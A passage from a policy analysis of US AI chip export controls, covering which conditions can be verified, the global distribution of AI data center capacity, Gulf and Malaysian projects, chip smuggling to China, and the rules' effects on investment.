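The United States encourages such efforts partly by threatening import restrictions and Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats give Malaysia a reason to act, but they could also make officials reluctant to report the diversion they find. The United States should not judge a government that uncovers a smuggling network more harshly than one that never looked for it.

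### Which conditions can officials check?

The easiest conditions to enforce concern objects that officials can count.

| Condition | Main evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on sales to China relative to US sales | The exporter's shipment records and customs data | Low |
| Chips stay at a declared site | Visits, tests of individual machines, and perhaps signed location replies | Moderate for large sites, high for scattered ones |
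| Buyer does not belong to a Chinese group | Company registers, shareholder agreements and payments | Moderate to high |
| Restricted companies rent no more than the threshold | Contracts, billing records and customer statements | High |
| Customer does not train models for a restricted company | The customer's files and its dealings with clients | Very high |
| Investment creates new US computing power | Project finances, and evidence of what would have happened otherwise | Very high |

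The last condition is hard to verify even when everyone is honest. An inspector can confirm that an Emirati fund paid for a data center in Texas, but can often only guess whether someone else would have built it otherwise.

BIS has moved toward the conditions lower in the table. It could have checked the Diffusion Rule's domestic-share threshold largely by counting chips. The remote-access rule is harder to enforce because it depends on who rents the chips and sometimes on whom the renter works for. BIS is taking on this work just as auditors have found that it was losing track of its existing checks.

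Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule does not establish how BIS will measure success. The number of prosecutions would be misleading because it could rise with either better enforcement or more smuggling. BIS could instead inspect a random sample of large foreign data centers each year and publish the share of chips it found in place and the share of rented capacity whose users it could identify.

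## Effects on where AI data centers are built

About 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself) and about 18% to all other countries. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips, data centers and AI models, bases these estimates on customs records and domestic production data.

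### A lead older than the controls

The United States was already far ahead in AI supercomputer performance before it controlled AI chip exports. Among the AI supercomputers identified in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), the United States had about 70% of total performance at the start of 2019 and about 75% in March 2025.

China's share changed much more, rising from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then falling to about 15% by March 2025. The fall appears to be an effect of the first chip controls, which came in October 2022, but part of it may not be real. Pilz and colleagues had data on so few systems that they were unsure whether the earlier rise had happened. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds for a similar reason.

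One of these figures for the American share counts supercomputers and the other estimates where chips went. The difference between 75% and 72% therefore does not necessarily show a decline. The investment manager GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026) puts the share much higher, at 93%. A count of known large sites could produce a figure like that, because the known sites are mostly American.

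Epoch AI compiles a count of AI data centers from satellite images, building permits and company statements. On November 30, 2026, it listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The five largest were all in the United States.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
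| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one H100 has in 8-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers about 46% of the world's AI computing power, though the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance its coverage, but it still misses many under 100 megawatts (MW). The ranking changes fast. Three days earlier, Epoch had ranked DayOne Nusajaya, a 473 MW site in the Malaysian state of Johor, fifth in the world by power.

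### Location, ownership and use

A chip in Johor can be owned by an American company and used by a customer in Shanghai. American export rules have depended on each of these facts: location in the Diffusion Rule's thresholds, ownership in the headquarters test, and use in the remote-access rule.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their chips are abroad, so a country can host a large data center industry and control little of it. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a study that counted a country as fully sovereign in computing only if it had both data centers on its territory and domestic companies running them. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified.

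It is hardest to trace who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI has disclosed the total electric capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Most AI computing power probably goes to other work, such as choosing advertisements. For many sites, Epoch does not know who uses the chips or how the users divide them.

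### Testing the thresholds on real companies

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's limits, but it is possible to ask whether companies would have broken them. The 50% limit on chips outside the United States would not have troubled the five big owners as a group. By Epoch's figures, 28% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States. If the five owned every chip of it, their share abroad would be:

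28 ÷ 71 = 39%

The group owns few if any of the chips in China. Excluding China's 10% lowers the share to 25%, and the actual share must be lower still because many other companies own chips abroad. The result is rough because the two estimates cover different periods, but it leaves a wide margin. Even if the group owned all the computing power outside the United States and China, it could exceed the limit only if the American share of the world's total were below 55%.

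By the same calculation, the group almost certainly met the 75% threshold, the share that had to be in the United States and its closest allies. It could have fallen short only if it owned almost every chip outside the United States and China and had hardly any of them in allied countries such as Japan and Germany.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the best place to test the 7% limit for a single country outside the allied group. Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, is planned to have 1 GW of capacity, of which the first 200 MW were due in 2026. Oracle is one of its partners. At the three largest Nvidia-based sites for which Epoch names an owner other than Meta, each megawatt supports about 1,200 H100-equivalents.

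The best available figure for Microsoft is its budget. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional feature, reports that the company will spend more than $7.9 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the UAE from 2026 through 2029, bringing its total since 2023 to $15.2 billion. Epoch estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including the chips. At that price, $7.9 billion would buy about 208 MW.

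| Chips in the UAE | H100-equivalents | Total the owner would need worldwide to stay within 7% |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 240,000 | 3.4 million |
| All 1 GW of Stargate UAE | 1.2 million | 17 million |
| Microsoft's $7.9 billion for 2026–2029 | 250,000 | 3.6 million |
| Microsoft's full $15.2 billion | 480,000 | 6.9 million |

Microsoft could probably have carried out its plan. Its Atlanta site alone has 769,000 H100-equivalents, so it would need the equivalent of five to nine such sites by 2029. The UAE estimates are also on the high side, because some of the money will go to ordinary cloud services and buildings without AI chips.

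Oracle would have had much less room under the limit. If it owned all the chips in the first 200 MW, it would need more than three times its capacity at Abilene to stay within the limit. If it owned the whole gigawatt, it would need nearly as much computing power as all 99 sites on Epoch's list combined. Oracle would then have had to share the site with other owners or build less of it.

The result could change depending on who will own the chips, which is not public. Chips owned by the Emirati company G42 would have counted toward its own National VEU cap, which for 2027 was the equivalent of 320,000 H100s, or about 270 MW. The 200 MW may also include cooling, which would mean up to about 30% fewer chips at the site. Even so, the Diffusion Rule would almost certainly have prevented a few companies from filling a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi this decade. Its 50% limit, the best-known condition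 for building at home, would have had much less effect.

### The Gulf

The Abu Dhabi campus is still mostly a plan. In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the first chips had arrived and that 200 MW would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August, an executive at Khazna, the G42 company building the site, said that two 100 MW buildings had been enclosed within about a year of the announcement and that customers would get capacity before the end of 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) promised 500 MW by the end of the year. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that by late October it was unclear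 how far the work had got, and that everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

War then changed the plans for the Stargate campus in the UAE. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged the structures of two Amazon Web Services data centers in the country and disrupted their power supply, according to Amazon. In April, an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. According to The National, Reuters reported in September that the UAE was reworking the campus into a network of smaller sites, with underground facilities, air defenses and duplicate power and cooling.

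Splitting the campus into separate sites would make it harder to destroy but worse for training large models, which works best when the chips are close together. Each site would also need its own grid connection and backup generators. An investor weighing Abu Dhabi against Texas now has to consider the risk of missile attacks, which is separate from BIS's conditions on chip exports.

The UAE's main attraction for data centers is electricity. State-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, so a data center can get power quickly. They still have to build a lot of infrastructure. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers did in 2025, and the full 5 GW would raise national consumption by a quarter. A $6.1 billion solar and battery project, due in 2027, is to supply 1 GW around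 the clock.

Saudi Arabia's Humain has a similar gap between targets and working machines. It aims for 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). In September 2026, TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reported that Humain had Nvidia and AMD systems in service but did not give their capacity. Humain's expanded agreement with Nvidia covers up to 84 MW, about 5% of the 2027 target.

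| Project | Announced | Firmer plans | Reported in operation by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | 1 GW first phase, with 200 MW due in 2026 | No confirmed capacity |
| Humain | 3 GW by 2030 | Up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems; 100 MW under construction at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | Nvidia and AMD systems of undisclosed size |

The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 14 MW of Humain's planned 84 MW, or about 6,000 chips, was to start arriving in late 2026. The other 70 MW, due from mid-2027, depends on final agreements, and Humain would reserve 50 MW of that for an unnamed American client. At Oxagon, the cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 MW, starting in late 2027. Much of Saudi Arabia's new computing power would therefore serve foreign customers.

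Humain wants to sign customers before it builds, then use their contracts to raise money. This suggests it is short of committed customers and capital as well as chips. The Blackwell part of the 84 MW plan would use only about a sixth of the 35,000 chips BIS approved for Humain in 2025. A Diffusion Rule cap of 270 MW would have ruled out the 1.7 GW target, but would not have blocked anything Humain is known to have built so far.

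### Johor and the rest of Malaysia

Industry sources quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* put Malaysia's data center capacity at 1.4 GW and estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market. Most of the growth is in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. In November 2026, the country had 55 data centers in operation and had approved 117 in all. Planned projects with a secured electricity supply total 12.3 GW, nearly nine times present capacity, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*.

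Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor in the country, ahead of China and Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Malaysia thus depends on both the American companies that the November rule exempts and the Chinese customers it restricts.

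The rule could affect nearly all of the Chinese business that uses advanced chips, because its threshold for remote access is only about 760 H100s, or about 0.6 MW at 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Nvidia already required its cloud partners in Malaysia to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their services. That limit kept them just under the "more than half" level at which BIS now says its older headquarters control applies, but it does not keep a large data center under the new threshold.

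The Malaysian government told data center operators using advanced chips to follow the American rule, and trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). His ministry does not know how much is at stake because it had no details about the operators' customers in China, which nobody had previously required them to disclose (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*).

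Analysts think demand for Malaysian data centers is more likely to come from different customers than to collapse. Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, thinks it will shift toward American companies and operators without Chinese links. Kenanga also suggests that American cloud companies could bring more work to Malaysia if they cannot build fast enough at home. The bank CIMB considered a worst case in which data centers lose six months of operation and builders postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that this would take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027.

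A property consultant in Johor said that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". He said this within weeks of the rule taking effect, before most operators could know whether BIS would license their Chinese business. A contractor with a signed order from Google will notice little change, but an operator that borrowed to build for one Shenzhen company may have to find a new tenant by mid-February.

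### Chinese companies' computing abroad

If half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW served Chinese customers and consisted entirely of recent Nvidia systems, it would provide about 840,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's figures imply a total of about 2 million in China at the end of 2025, since its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is roughly a third of the total. The real amount in Malaysia must be well below 840,000, because many data centers there run social media and shopping sites and some have older chips. But even a third of 840,000 would be more than three times the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

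Horinger's low computing capacity per megawatt also helps explain why Chinese companies rent abroad. It has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,200 at the big American sites. The software for Chinese chips is also less reliable and poorly documented, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

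There is little direct evidence that Chinese companies train AI models in Malaysia. The Straits Times spoke to a former project manager at a China-linked AI computing firm with a data center in Johor. In 2025, Malaysia investigated reports that a Chinese company there was using Nvidia servers to develop AI. It found no evidence of illegal chip trading, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, but that finding did not establish what the company used the servers for. Renting them for training was generally legal at the time. Chinese companies probably use a lot of computing power in Malaysia, but there is no good public estimate of how much of it is used to train models, or which models they train.

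Data on where chips are located do not count the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. Epoch AI notes that its smuggling estimates leave this out, and its figure of 10% of the world's AI computing power for China covers chips that ended up in the country. Chinese companies' real share is therefore higher than 10%, perhaps by several percentage points.

Some chips may also have left Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a sale it had made to a Malaysian customer a year earlier. Gigabyte said it had the necessary permits and that the buyer had promised not to resell to restricted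 destinations.

### Money, power and permits in the United States

Data center construction in the United States is growing independently of the export rules. ORF Middle East, a think tank, puts spending by the largest cloud companies at about $256 billion in 2024 and a projected $600 billion to $750 billion in 2026. Google alone expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion. Investment in AI data centers and their equipment reached 1.4% of American economic output in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

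At Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion would pay for almost 16 GW. The companies will build less than that in the United States, since they also spend on other things and in other countries. But even half of that 16 GW would be hard for the grid to supply in a year, because American data centers of all kinds drew only about 31 GW in 2025.

Epoch found that the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, but a new campus can wait years for a grid connection. Some developers therefore install their own gas turbines, which need air quality permits, as do backup diesel generators. Money may also become a limit. In June 2026, Epoch projected that by the third quarter the five largest companies would be spending more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in.

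*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips Robins et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) models how companies choose a country for a data center. "Time to power", meaning how soon a data center can start running, matters most in their model, and electricity prices and tax incentives come second. Phillips Robins et al. estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life, which is over 5% of its value. A company should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to start a year sooner. The United States and the UAE ranked highest.

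The same reasoning applies to export licenses, because a data center without chips is as idle as one without electricity. If the American figure held in Johor, a local operator that waited six months for BIS to decide on 100 MW of chips would lose about $250 million, even if BIS then approved them. An American competitor next door would lose nothing, so delays may affect who builds in Malaysia more than the few licenses BIS refuses.

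### What can be put down to the conditions

These conditions have had very little effect so far on where AI data centers are built. Companies never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, and the remote-access rule has been in force for only a few weeks. The Diffusion Rule may have made companies hurry or postpone foreign orders between January and May 2025, but a large data center takes longer than that to plan and build.

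Other causes could explain where most AI data centers are built. American companies have the most capital, and many of their customers are in the United States. Some customers want their data kept in a particular country. Microsoft, for example, has promised to keep European customers' data in Europe, and AMD, Cisco and Humain advertise their Saudi system as giving customers more control over where their data stays (The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026)). Such demands can lead companies to build in Frankfurt or Riyadh even if Ohio would be cheaper.

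The November rule's effect on investment is hard to measure, even though BIS imposed the rule on five countries at once. A study could compare investment in Malaysia before and after the rule with investment in similar countries that BIS left off the list. But BIS chose the five because chip shipments to them were rising fast, and that growth might have slowed anyway. Projects that leave Malaysia may also go to the comparison countries, which would make the effect look up to twice as large as it was.

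The timing also makes it hard to separate the rule's effects from those of the Megaspeed scandal, which broke in the same month. YTL Power, whose data center business is one of Nvidia's partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value in the week of November 10, before the rule came out. On November 24, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist. Nvidia has also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If that pause applies to every buyer, it also delays shipments to American companies that the rule exempts.

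A comparison inside Malaysia would be better. American and Japanese cloud companies there face the same power supply, land prices and scandal, but only the Japanese ones need a license. If the Japanese companies' projects fell behind after November 2026 and had not done so before, the license requirement would be the most likely reason. A researcher would need to know when each site got its power and its chips, who owns the chips, and who rents them. Announcements cannot replace these data, as Abu Dhabi and Humain show. Malaysia's planned disclosure law and the monthly reports to BIS on exempt sales should supply some of them, though BIS has not promised to publish the reports.

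### Two predictions

Supporters of strict conditions expect them to keep the most advanced computing in the United States. The end of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 was a partial test. If the rule's thresholds had been keeping computing power in the country, companies should have begun moving it abroad once the rule ended. By November 2026, the five largest sites were all still American, and the most ambitious foreign project had no confirmed capacity. This suggests American companies were building at home for reasons other than the rule.

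This was an early test, though, because sales to the UAE still needed licenses until July 2026, and a campus that companies began planning in 2025 would only now be opening. Companies are also likely to face more pressure to build abroad if American grids cannot keep up with demand. A cap like the 7% limit would then matter much more, because companies short of power would want to put a large share of their chips in the few places that have it to spare. If the United States ever wants conditions that keep frontier computing at home, it will need them most during such a shortage, when they would also burden American companies most.

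Critics predict that conditions will drive buyers to other suppliers, usually meaning Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch estimates that even with ten times as much smuggled memory as China's own usable supply, Huawei's output in 2028 would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that a hundredfold increase by 2027 would still leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

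This prediction looks wrong for the next two years or so, at least for large data centers, because buyers cannot switch to chips that do not exist. A Malaysian bank analyst, however, expects cloud companies to spread future orders among several suppliers. Humain already does, but its suppliers, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, are all American. The Chinese companies that stand to lose their rented chips in Johor have the most reason to turn to Huawei, but they will be competing with other buyers in China for its output.
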